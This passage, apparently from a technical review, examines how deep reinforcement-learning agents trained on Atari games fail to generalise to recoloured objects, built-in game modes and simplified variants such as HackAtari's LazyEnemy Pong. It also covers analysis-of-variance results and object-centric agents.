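The same paper connects this work with the memorised action sequences of the Brute. In tests on simulated walking and swimming robots, Zhang, Wu and Pineau replaced the whole camera image with random noise. PPO and A2C learned to move just as well as with the real image, so the agents must have been following a routine that did not depend on what they saw. The researchers concluded that agents cannot play most Atari games this way, because scores fell when the background video made the screen harder to interpret. They allowed that an agent may be ignoring the screen in the few games where the video made little difference.

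### Recoloured bricks

Recolouring an object is a smaller change than adding one, since everything stays where it was. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared four algorithms on Breakout with recoloured bricks. DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values, with DQN predicting the average future reward for each action and QR-DQN predicting a range of possible rewards. A2C and PPO learn a probability for each action. All four used the same three convolutional layers followed by 512 units, so differences between them come from how they learn.

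The researchers trained ten agents with each algorithm. After every million training steps, they ran each agent for ten games on the normal screen and ten on the altered one, and calculated

Δr = (score on altered game − score on normal game) / score on normal game

A Δr of 0 means that the change made no difference, and −1 means that the agent scored nothing on the altered game. An agent that scores 400 points normally and 20 with recoloured bricks has a Δr of −0.95. Δr does not subtract the score of random play, unlike the performance change that other researchers use. This makes little difference in Breakout once an agent scores in the hundreds.

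As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changes a similar number of pixels. The table also gives approximate scores on the normal game at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Normal score | Δr, bricks recoloured | Δr, score and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 200 | approaches −1 | no measurable effect |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | approaches −1 | no measurable effect |
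| A2C | about 400 | about 0 | no measurable effect |
| PPO | about 400 | about 0 | no measurable effect |

QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game but lost nearly all of its score when the bricks changed colour, so its normal score did not predict the failure. After the frames were converted to grey, only the bricks' brightness differed. Delfosse and colleagues have also recoloured objects in a wider range of Atari games.

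Beylier and colleagues had reason to expect this pattern from measuring how much each object on the screen contributed to the network's output. Their method traces the output back through the layers and divides it among the input pixels, and they call an object's share the agent's "attention" to it. At first, attention to the bricks and the score fell in all four algorithms, while attention to the ball and paddle rose. Later the algorithms diverged, and the bricks came to account for about 60% of attention in DQN and QR-DQN, against about 20% in A2C and PPO.

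Maps like these are poor evidence when researchers only look at them and guess what the agent is doing. Beylier and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers had tested only 7% of such claims by experiment. Their own recolouring experiment was such a test, and its results matched the measurements. Three other methods of calculating the shares also gave the bricks a large role in DQN and QR-DQN, although one gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the others did.

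It is less clear why DQN depends so heavily on the bricks. The number of bricks left affects how much reward remains, so it makes sense for Q-values to depend on them to some extent. But A2C and PPO, like A3C, also predict future reward, using earlier layers shared with the policy. Predicting reward is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason.

Beylier and colleagues suspected the memory of past experience, which DQN and QR-DQN use and the other two do not. Because these algorithms train on the same stored moments many times, a rare but informative arrangement of bricks can have a large influence. They trained both algorithms with memories of 100 to one million experiences. In the larger memories, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller memories also coped better with recoloured bricks, while scoring about the same on the normal game. The effect was weaker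 for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute there. Each result comes from only three agents.

Recolouring the bricks did not affect A2C, but the closely related A3C agent collapsed when Gamrian and Goldberg added a single brick-sized rectangle. The location of the changes could explain the difference. The bricks contributed little to A2C's choices, whereas the rectangle sat in the middle of the screen, where the ball passes, and the ball strongly influenced those choices. The networks also differed, as Gamrian and Goldberg's agent received one frame at a time and kept a memory of earlier frames inside the network. Neither team ran the other's test, so an A2C agent unaffected by recoloured bricks might still fail when a rectangle appears.

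## The games' own modes and difficulty switches

Researchers designed the altered games described so far and could have chosen changes likely to break the agents, but many Atari cartridges came with variations of their own. Two console switches, one for the game mode and one for the difficulty, could speed up the enemies, hide them or give the player a new ability. Machado and colleagues added these switches to the ALE, which had previously offered only the default setting of each game. They call each combination of mode and difficulty a "flavor".

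Machado and colleagues expected the flavors of a game to suit research on transfer, in which an agent uses what it learned in one task to do better in another. Flavors look alike and have similar rules, so the researchers thought "negative transfer", where earlier training slows later learning, was less likely between them than between unrelated games.

### Regularisation

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) reported the first results on these modes in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN on one version of a game, tested it on others, and found that it had overfit to the training version. They then tried two standard remedies, ℓ2 regularisation and dropout.

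ℓ2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

quantity to reduce = error in the Q-values + λ × (sum of the squares of all weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ordinary gradient descent, each update multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 before adjusting it to reduce the error, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks towards zero. This matters for DQN's fully connected layer, which has 3,136 weights for each of its 512 units, or about 1.6 million of the network's 1.7 million weights. Some of these weights respond to paddle-like patterns in a row where no paddle appeared during training, so training had no reason to adjust them. Because the penalty shrinks them, a paddle that later appears in that row should disturb the network less, by an amount that depends on λ and the length of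 training.

Dropout switches off a new random selection of units at each training update and scales up the others to compensate. With a dropout rate of 10%, about 51 of the layer's 512 units are off at any update. Because any unit may be off, the network has to base its output on many units rather than on one that happens to recognise a particular screen. After training, all the units are used.

Neither regularisation technique helps much under the usual Atari protocol, because researchers test the agent on the game it trained on, where overfitting does not hurt its performance. Farebrother et al. found that on other modes, regularisation helped DQN learn more general features, which it could reuse and fine-tune on similar versions with less new experience.

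However, regularisation cannot supply information that the training game lacks. In one Breakout mode, for example, the ball passes through the bricks, and an agent cannot learn the consequences of that from the default game.

### Seventy-two versions of three games

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea on a larger scale. They point out that Farebrother and his co-authors had selected a few representative versions of four games. To avoid this selection, Rusu and colleagues used every single-player version of the three bestsellers among those games.

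The original designers built these versions by combining a few kinds of change, and some manuals printed the combinations as a grid. Rusu and colleagues call each kind of change a factor. The design is factorial, meaning that every setting of each factor occurs with every setting of the others.

| Game | Factors | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | wider cannon; moving shields; zigzagging bombs; faster bombs; invisible invaders (each on or off) | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
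| Breakout | narrower paddle (on or off); rules (standard, timed, or "Breakthru", where the ball goes through bricks); extras (none, steerable ball, catchable ball, invisible wall) | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 |
| Freeway | how far a collision knocks the chicken back (one lane or to the kerb); traffic density (four levels); car speeds (constant or random) | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |

Their agent was Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that corrects DQN's overestimated Q-values, replays some stored experiences more often than others, and predicts the distribution of possible future rewards instead of only the average. All the agents trained with sticky actions.

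The researchers first trained agents from scratch on each of the 72 versions, for 200 million steps each. These "variant-experts" show what the method can achieve on a version when it trains on that version, which is the comparison missing from Kansky and colleagues' test of A3C. The researchers then ran the agents trained on the default game on all the other versions, with no further training, and calculated

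normalised score = 100 × (default agent's score) / (variant-expert's score)

A score of 100% means that training on the default game was as good as training on the version itself. The scale can overstate the default agent's performance for two reasons. It does not subtract the score of random play, so an agent that has learned nothing useful for a version of Space Invaders can still score well above 0%. The variant-experts also generally fall some way short of the best possible play, so a default agent can exceed 100% because the expert is weak.

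In Timed Breakout, the ball behaves exactly as in the standard game, but the screen shows the elapsed time instead of the score. Agents trained on this version did surprisingly badly, and some agents trained on the standard game outscored them.

### How analysis of variance separates the factors

To find out which changes mattered, Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance, a statistical method for splitting the differences between scores according to their sources. With two factors, the idea is to write each agent's score as a sum:

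score = overall average + effect of factor A + effect of factor B + extra effect of combining A and B + difference between agents on the same version

An interaction is the extra effect two changes have together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster bombs lower an agent's score by 200 points and moving shields lower it by 100. Without an interaction, both changes together would lower it by 300. If the score drops by 600, the other 300 points come from the interaction, which testing one change at a time would not reveal.

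For each factor, the method then calculates

F = (variation in scores linked to the factor, per independent comparison) / (variation among agents on the same version, per independent comparison)

If a factor has no effect, F should be close to 1, since the factor explains no more than chance differences between agents do. A large F means the effect is clearly distinguishable from those differences, but F does not measure how many points were lost. The table shows the F values for the variant-experts' scores and for the default agents' zero-shot scores. Asterisks mark the two values that were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors at once.

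| Game | Factor | F, trained on each version | F, trained on the default only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Wider cannon | 115.9 | 319.4 |
| | Invisible invaders | 1,000.6 | 208.1 |
| | Faster bombs | 314.1 | 251.0 |
| | Zigzagging bombs | 12.1 | 6.5* |
| | Moving shields | 125.5 | 116.6 |
| | Interactions | 1,341.4 | 117.6 |
| Breakout | Narrower paddle | 56.3 | 182.2 |
| | Rules | 1,368.7 | 476.9 |
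| | Extras | 179.8 | 177.6 |
| | Interactions | 23.0 | 31.4 |
| Freeway | Knocked back further | 1.4* | 15.9 |
| | Car speeds | 91.4 | 211.6 |
| | Traffic density | 453.8 | 1,524.2 |
| | Interactions | 274.8 | 100.0 |

The left-hand column shows that some versions are harder for the method even when it trains on them. Invisible invaders substantially reduced the experts' scores, but an invisible wall in Breakout made almost no difference. A likely reason is that the invaders move and drop bombs while the agent sees only the last few frames, whereas a Breakout player who keeps returning the ball will hit bricks without seeing them.

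Freeway's difficulty switch, which makes the penalty for a collision harsher, gives the clearest evidence of a failure to transfer. Agents trained with the harsher penalty scored about the same as agents trained without it, so the switch did not make the game noticeably harder to learn. It still significantly affected agents trained only on the default game, though much less than heavier traffic did.

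In Space Invaders, the wider cannon had the largest F of any single change in the zero-shot test. It changes little on the screen but makes the player easier to hit. An agent that has learned how far to move to dodge with a narrow cannon would be hit more often, although the experiment did not examine how the agents died.

### Transfer that works for some versions

Rusu and colleagues describe the amount of zero-shot transfer as surprising. It was highest in Breakout, but the default agents still scored lower than the variant-experts in most versions of all three games. Transfer was weakest where a version combined several changes, and the interactions between changes were significant in all three games. An agent's loss under two combined changes is therefore hard to predict from its loss under each one alone, which is a reason for caution about studies that alter one thing at a time.

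These results contrast with the near-total collapse in performance that Gamrian and Goldberg saw after adding a rectangle to Breakout. The agents were different, however, and the cartridge versions reuse the same drawings of invaders, bricks and cars, while the rectangle was a shape the network had never seen. A network that has learned to respond to the ball and paddle may cope better with a new rule for the bricks than with an unfamiliar object.

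The overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact size of any one F value. Rusu and colleagues tried many training settings on each version and kept the three best agents, to avoid blaming a version for a poor choice of settings. But three selected agents probably differ less than three ordinary ones would, which makes the F values larger. The zero-shot analysis also used raw scores, so a change that makes the game harder for any player counts as a strong effect.

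The researchers then ran the agent trained on each version on all versions of the same game, including its own, which makes 32 × 32 combinations for Space Invaders alone. The default version was often not the best one to train on, particularly when the test version had several changes. In each of the three games, an agent picked at random from the three that transfer best to a version has a median normalised score above 40%, which is higher than the default agent's. In Breakout, an agent picked at random from all the other versions did worse than the default agent.

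Choosing among the best three agents requires first trying the agents on the new version, so the result estimates what a good choice of training version could achieve and is not strictly zero-shot. Still, the agents all share one algorithm and one kind of network, so the differences between them come largely from the version each was trained on.

### What more training recovers

Rusu and colleagues also trained the default agents on each new version for another 10 million steps, a twentieth of the training the variant-experts had. As a control, they trained new agents from scratch for the same number of steps. In most versions, the fine-tuned agents beat both the control and the default agents without fine-tuning, but the gain varied a great deal. In Freeway, earlier training added less because agents starting from scratch also learned a lot in 10 million steps.

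Gamrian and Goldberg found that fine-tuning never beat training from scratch on their altered Breakout screens. This does not directly contradict the results of Rusu and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Gamrian and Goldberg trained every agent for 60 million frames and looked at how soon it reached a high score, while Rusu and colleagues compared scores after a short, fixed amount of practice. A fine-tuned agent can score higher early on and still take as long as a new agent to reach a high score. The teams also used different algorithms, and Rusu and colleagues adjusted the training settings to suit fast learning.

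Researchers disagree about how much a new mode changes a game. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared ways of pretraining a network on a collection of games before fine-tuning it. On changed modes of those games, pretraining that taught the network about rewards worked best, as it had in the main experiment. The paper takes this as a sign that a mode change is slight, often just a different colour or shape for an object. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) had agents adapt to a series of four versions of each of five games. It says that a new mode typically changes how the game behaves without adding new objects to the screen.

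Both descriptions fit some of the versions that Rusu and colleagues tested, but the first paper's conclusion is based on agents that had trained further on the new mode. An agent can lose much of its score when it first meets a change, as with the wider cannon, even if the change matters little after further training.

### Training on several versions at once

If agents fail because they train on a single version of a game, training on several should help. Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They used IMPALA, an actor-critic method like A3C in which many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. They pretrained an agent on several versions of one Atari game, then tested it on versions it had not trained on, both before and after fine-tuning. Using only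 one game reduces interference, which occurs when learning one task degrades what the network has learned about another.

The total amount of pretraining data stayed fixed while the number of game versions varied, so an agent trained on more versions had less practice on each. It still generalised better to the unseen versions, so the gain came from variety, not from extra experience.

The advantage of varied pretraining could still be present after 200 million frames of fine-tuning on the new version, as much data as DQN usually receives in its whole training. Taiga and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining gives the network a better internal representation of the game. An earlier workshop version, *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the advantage could be larger after fine-tuning than before it, but the published paper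 claims only that it can persist.

Taiga and colleagues also found that a larger network became critical for good performance as the number of pretraining versions grew. Atari researchers have mostly used small networks, which are enough for one game but may be unable to fit many versions. In Witty and colleagues' study of Amidar, a smaller fully connected layer generalised somewhat better, but that agent trained on only one version, and spare capacity can then go into memorising it.

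### Is the method at fault, or the single training game?

Several of these results suggest that the failures come from the training game. The same algorithm usually plays a version better after training on it, and Taiga and colleagues improved play on unseen versions without adding any data. On this view, an agent trained on one version cannot tell which of that version's features will stay the same in others, and this missing information is not a fault of the learning rule.

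The objection to the method is that it needs the variety at all. The designers meant human players to progress through these versions, and some manuals recommended starting with the default game and moving on. Someone who has learned the default game of Space Invaders knows to keep a wider cannon away from the bombs without having played that version. However, Rusu and colleagues did not test people, so the size of the human advantage on these 72 versions is unknown. People also have years of experience with moving objects, while the agents start from random weights.

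Varied training could help in two ways that the experiments do not fully separate. The agent may learn something general, such as that bombs are dangerous however they fall, or the training versions may cover more situations, so that less of a new version is unfamiliar. The second explanation is especially plausible for cartridge versions because they recombine a small set of changes. An agent that has practised with moving shields in one version and faster bombs in another has already seen both changes when it plays a version that combines them. A stricter test would leave one factor, such as zigzagging bombs, out of training and then test the agent on it.

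## Easier versions of the same game and the shortcuts they expose

Many cartridge versions are harder than the default game, so a lower score on them is hard to interpret. A lower score on an easier version is much less ambiguous. If a change makes Pong easier for anyone who watches the ball, an agent that starts losing was probably not relying on the ball. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have based a series of tests on this idea, starting with a weakness they found in Pong agents.

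### Reading the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, the computer moves the opponent's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so the height of this paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent that positions its own paddle according to the opponent's will often be in the right place to return the ball. Nothing in training discourages this, because the opponent follows the same rule in every game. The opponent's paddle can therefore serve as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training game but is not what the task depends on.

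Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this shortcut with agents whose decisions a person can read. They call them SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. An extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a previous position, a size, a colour and an orientation.
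2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network chooses the action from these quantities. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of tests on named quantities.

The researchers assumed a working object extractor and took the objects from the emulator. After 20 million frames of training on each of nine games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary pixel agents or better.

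A SCoBot's decisions refer to named quantities, so the researchers could see that an agent was using the opponent's position to place its paddle. To test whether pixel agents did the same, they hid the opponent while it went on playing. The pixel agent could no longer catch the ball, even though the ball was still visible.

The researchers could correct the SCoBot by deleting the vertical distance between the two paddles from its list of relations, which forced it to rely on other quantities such as the ball's position. A pixel agent has no such list to edit. The researchers could also add a reward based on the relations, such as a penalty that grows with the paddle's distance from the ball. Both methods require knowing in advance which relation is misleading.

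### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

Researchers often use importance maps, also called saliency maps, to find out what a pixel agent relies on. The map that Beylier and colleagues used for the Pong agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. But such a map does not show how the network uses each part. An agent that judged its timing from the ball and its paddle's height from the opponent's paddle could produce much the same map as one that played properly.

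Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already raised this problem in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the survey that Beylier and colleagues cite. In 90 papers they found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. All 46 treated a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

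Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim about Breakout, that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball through it. They trained an A2C agent and ran it in Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. In one frame, the saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right in one test, and mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together in another. In both tests, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel to its new position.

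This is good evidence that the original map did not show a general skill of aiming at tunnels. The researchers compared maps rather than shots, so the result does not show where the agent sends the ball, and the agent might still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. They also chose the agent arbitrarily, because they aimed to demonstrate a method.

Saliency maps are usually made by blurring or masking pixels, which can produce a picture that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead moved the objects and let the game draw the new screen, so each altered picture showed a specific game state. Doing the same with the original Atari games requires editing the console's memory.

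### Editing the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold most of the information that changes during a game, including the positions of moving objects. To find out what each byte does, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (*OCAtari*, 2023) recorded games while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered bytes to see what changed on the screen. Their tool lists a game's objects from memory about 50 times faster than the vision program. On seven games, its average accuracy score for detecting objects was 94 out of 100, compared with 77 and 32 for two neural networks designed to discover objects.

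*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used the same knowledge to change games while they ran, by overwriting the relevant bytes. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Pong stores the opponent's height twice, in bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 21 moves the paddle, but changing byte 50 has no effect because the game ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step.

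The variation called LazyEnemy uses this byte to remove the shortcut:

1. At each step, the program compares the ball's horizontal position with the previous one to work out which way the ball is travelling.
2. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its value when it hit the ball, so that its paddle stands still.
3. After the agent returns the ball, the program stops interfering and the opponent follows the ball as usual.

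The ball follows the same rules, and the agent still has to hit it. The opponent should be easier to beat because it no longer gets into position early, but its vertical position no longer indicates where the ball is going.

The researchers trained some PPO agents for 10 million frames on the original games and others on the variations. At least three people played both versions of each game. The table shows average scores for some of the variations.

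| Game and change | PPO on original game | Same agents on changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
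| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Pong gives the clearest result. An agent that won comfortably in the original game lost heavily in LazyEnemy, where the opponent stands still. Agents trained on LazyEnemy scored slightly higher than agents trained and tested on the original, so the change did not make the game harder to learn. Hiding the opponent and freezing it remove the same cue, and the agent fails in both cases, which makes the shortcut explanation much more convincing than either test would alone.

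Kangaroo needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can also score by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys and coconuts, the climb is safe, and people scored about five times as much. The PPO agents scored nothing, even when they trained on this version. They had probably learned to earn points from the monkeys, and without them rarely or never reached the joey, so they received no reward to learn from. The agents had learned something other than what the designers intended, but they failed on the easier version largely because they explored too little, and their failure does not show that they misread the screen.

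### Six algorithms on 32 variations

By 2025, HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In their 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, using six pixel-based algorithms: DQN, PPO, IMPALA and three descendants of DQN (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN). The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with the standard sticky-action probability of 0.25. Most came from public collections rather than the team's own training.

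The paper gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, but its appendix lists 32. Besides LazyEnemy, they include StoppedCars, which stops all the traffic in Freeway, and two versions of Space Invaders that shift the player's shields one or three pixels to the right.

To measure the effect of a change, Delfosse and colleagues calculated

performance change = [(score on variation − random score on variation) − (score on original − random score on original)] / |score on original − random score on original|

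Random play scores about −20.6 on both versions of Pong. DQN scored 19 on the original game and −15 on LazyEnemy, which are 39.6 and 5.6 points above random play. Its performance change is (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or −86%. A value near −100% means the agent does about as well as random play on the variation.

The next table gives interquartile mean scores on the original game and then on the variation. An interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad games. The figures for people come from a separate part of the study.

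| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, StoppedCars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Boxing, player recoloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
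| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every algorithm performed worse on average across the variations. On the human-normalised scale, which uses expert players as the reference, IMPALA lost about 50 percentage points and the other five lost between 100 and 140. IMPALA's average stayed above the expert's, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

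Scores sometimes rose in altered games. In Asterix, a variation that replaces the player's character with Obelix raised IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much in this variation, so part of the gain came from high scores being easier to get.

### Stopped cars, shifted shields and red bricks

In StoppedCars the cars don't move, so the chicken only has to walk, yet DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0 and M-DQN scored barely more. One possible reason is that in ordinary Freeway, an agent that waits for a gap eventually gets one. When the cars and the chicken are all still, the last four frames are identical, so a deterministic agent that chooses to wait once will keep waiting. The test settings added a random action only once in every thousand choices, too seldom to help much.

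Delfosse and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the results on a related version in which the cars stop at the edge of the screen. M-DQN scored 40 there, more than on the original game, while i-DQN still scored 0. Whether an agent gets stuck seems to depend on both the agent and where the stationary cars are.

In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. Because the frames are shrunk before they reach the network, a one-pixel shift moves the shields by only about half a pixel in its input. DQN's position-specific weights could explain some of this sensitivity. But PPO scored slightly higher after the one-pixel shift, and IMPALA lost only about 10%. DQN's scores on the original game varied widely, so the exact size of its loss is uncertain.

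DQN lost nearly all its score when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout, but its score rose from 123 to 144 when Delfosse and colleagues turned all the bricks red. In the latter experiment, i-DQN's score fell from 259 to 103. The agents came from different training runs, and the new colours may have produced different shades of grey, so neither experiment shows that DQN generally fails on recoloured bricks. Recolouring the paddle and ball lowered scores far more, as expected, since every agent has to track them.

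Delfosse and colleagues concluded that changing an agent's network design or way of reasoning affects its ability to adapt more than changing its algorithm does. IMPALA's results support this only weakly, because IMPALA had both a different algorithm and a more complex network. The main text states that PPO used the standard DQN network, but the appendix describes an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, PPO's performance fell far more than IMPALA's despite their similar networks, which would count against the conclusion.

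### How people played the same variations

To check that the variations were easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 73 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They did not select professional players. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. Participants received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for their scores. The study covered 15 games, with one variation of each.

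The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had not finished every phase, had clearly stopped playing or had technical problems. The final dataset therefore most likely includes 128 people, or eight or nine per game, but the paper does not explain the figure of 134.

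People's scores rose substantially on 11 games and less, but still clearly, on two others. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. On the performance-change formula, people lost about 37% in Ms. Pac-Man, while DQN lost about 90%. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired after a stressful game or may have learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. They define a simplification as a change that does not make people play worse, so the Ms. Pac-Man variation does not qualify, although they describe all 15 variations as simplifications.

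The human players all played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and kept learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Some of the human gains may therefore come from practice rather than from the easier game. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much. Practice alone is unlikely to explain gains as large as those in Kangaroo, but it could explain much of the small gain in Breakout.

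The percentages measure how much each player's performance changed, not who played better. In Pong, people improved by about 55% on LazyEnemy but still lost by about 12 points on average, while IMPALA won by 6. What these changes show about human and machine learning is a separate question.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network had transferred well in Breakout when it received a list of labelled objects. Delfosse and colleagues tested whether object-based input would also help PPO agents on the HackAtari variations. They compared pixel agents with agents that received one of four kinds of input:

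- Binary masks show only the objects, as plain shapes on an empty background.
- Object planes put each type of object on a separate image layer.
- A coordinate list gives the objects' types, positions and sizes as numbers.
- SCoBots receive objects and the relations between them, and choose actions with a decision tree.

| Game and change | Pixels | Binary masks | Object planes | Coordinate list | SCoBots |
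|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player recoloured red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway, StoppedCars | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

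New colours barely affected the object-based agents, largely because masks, planes and coordinates contain no colour. The result also depends on the extractor still finding the objects after the change. An extractor that reads positions from the console's memory is unaffected by recolouring, but one that recognises objects by colour would have to handle the new colours.

Changes to the gameplay caused much more trouble. The agent with the coordinate list received the ball's exact position, yet it lost by 20 points in LazyEnemy, almost the worst possible score. Object-based input makes it easier to learn to follow the ball, but an agent that can win by following the opponent may still do that. SCoBots, the design that lets researchers delete the relation between the paddles, kept their score.

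SCoBots lost the least overall, about 20 percentage points on the expert-human scale, and they lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. But they started from lower scores, and stable scores are less impressive when an agent has learned little of the game. In Breakout they scored 21 on the original game, against 391 for the pixel agent, and in Kangaroo they scored nothing on either version. The agents with masks and planes had trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, so the table cannot show how much the object-based input lowers scores in ordinary play.

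*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), the preprint that introduced the masks, cites Pong as an example of why agents need structured input. In the journal paper *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues study object planes, which they call object channels, as a way to reduce shortcut learning. The planes remove colour and texture but keep the layout of the screen, so an ordinary convolutional network can process them. In the 2025 results, an agent with planes kept nearly all its score on LazyEnemy and with recoloured objects, but lost about half of it in StoppedCars and nearly all of it in the new maze. The planes show where the ghosts are, but the network still has to learn how to navigate an unfamiliar maze.

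### Rewriting the games to change more of them

Editing memory can only alter what the console stores there. HackAtari can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, but cannot move the ladders, because the game does not keep their positions in memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change the rules, drawings and rewards directly in the code. The new games also run on a graphics processor, where a PPO agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour, which makes it much faster to train agents on many variations.

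To check whether the rewritten games differed from the originals in ways that matter, the researchers had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare the code with those rules. People then checked the results and played the two versions side by side. PPO had similar learning curves on both versions and scores of the same order of magnitude. Small differences in timing and collisions may remain, and the researchers warn that agents generally cannot be transferred directly from one simulator to the other. They present JAXtari as a test platform rather than an exact replacement for the emulator.

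The robustness tests used PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game. The agents then played the modified games without further training. The results include two measures of the change in performance. The signed average shows whether agents got better or worse, but gains on some variations can cancel losses on others. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, shows how strongly the modifications affected the agents.

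Performance fell on most of the modifications, including simplifications and purely visual changes, and rarely improved. This extends the earlier finding to a wider set of changes and a separate implementation of the games. The study is narrower in other ways, since the researchers tested one algorithm, switched off sticky actions and did not test human players on the variations.

Delfosse and colleagues also caution that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. One JAXtari modification of Beam Rider, a space shooter, penalises shooting and killing enemies. An agent trained to shoot will do badly even if it understands the original game perfectly, because it should now avoid shooting but cannot tell from four frames of the screen that the reward has changed. This kind of drop measures whether the agent can guess a new goal, which a person could not do either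 without seeing the score or reading the instructions. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement and reward separately, along with simplifications and harder versions, but their headline figure averages over all the modifications.

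## How a tiny change to every pixel alters the agent's action

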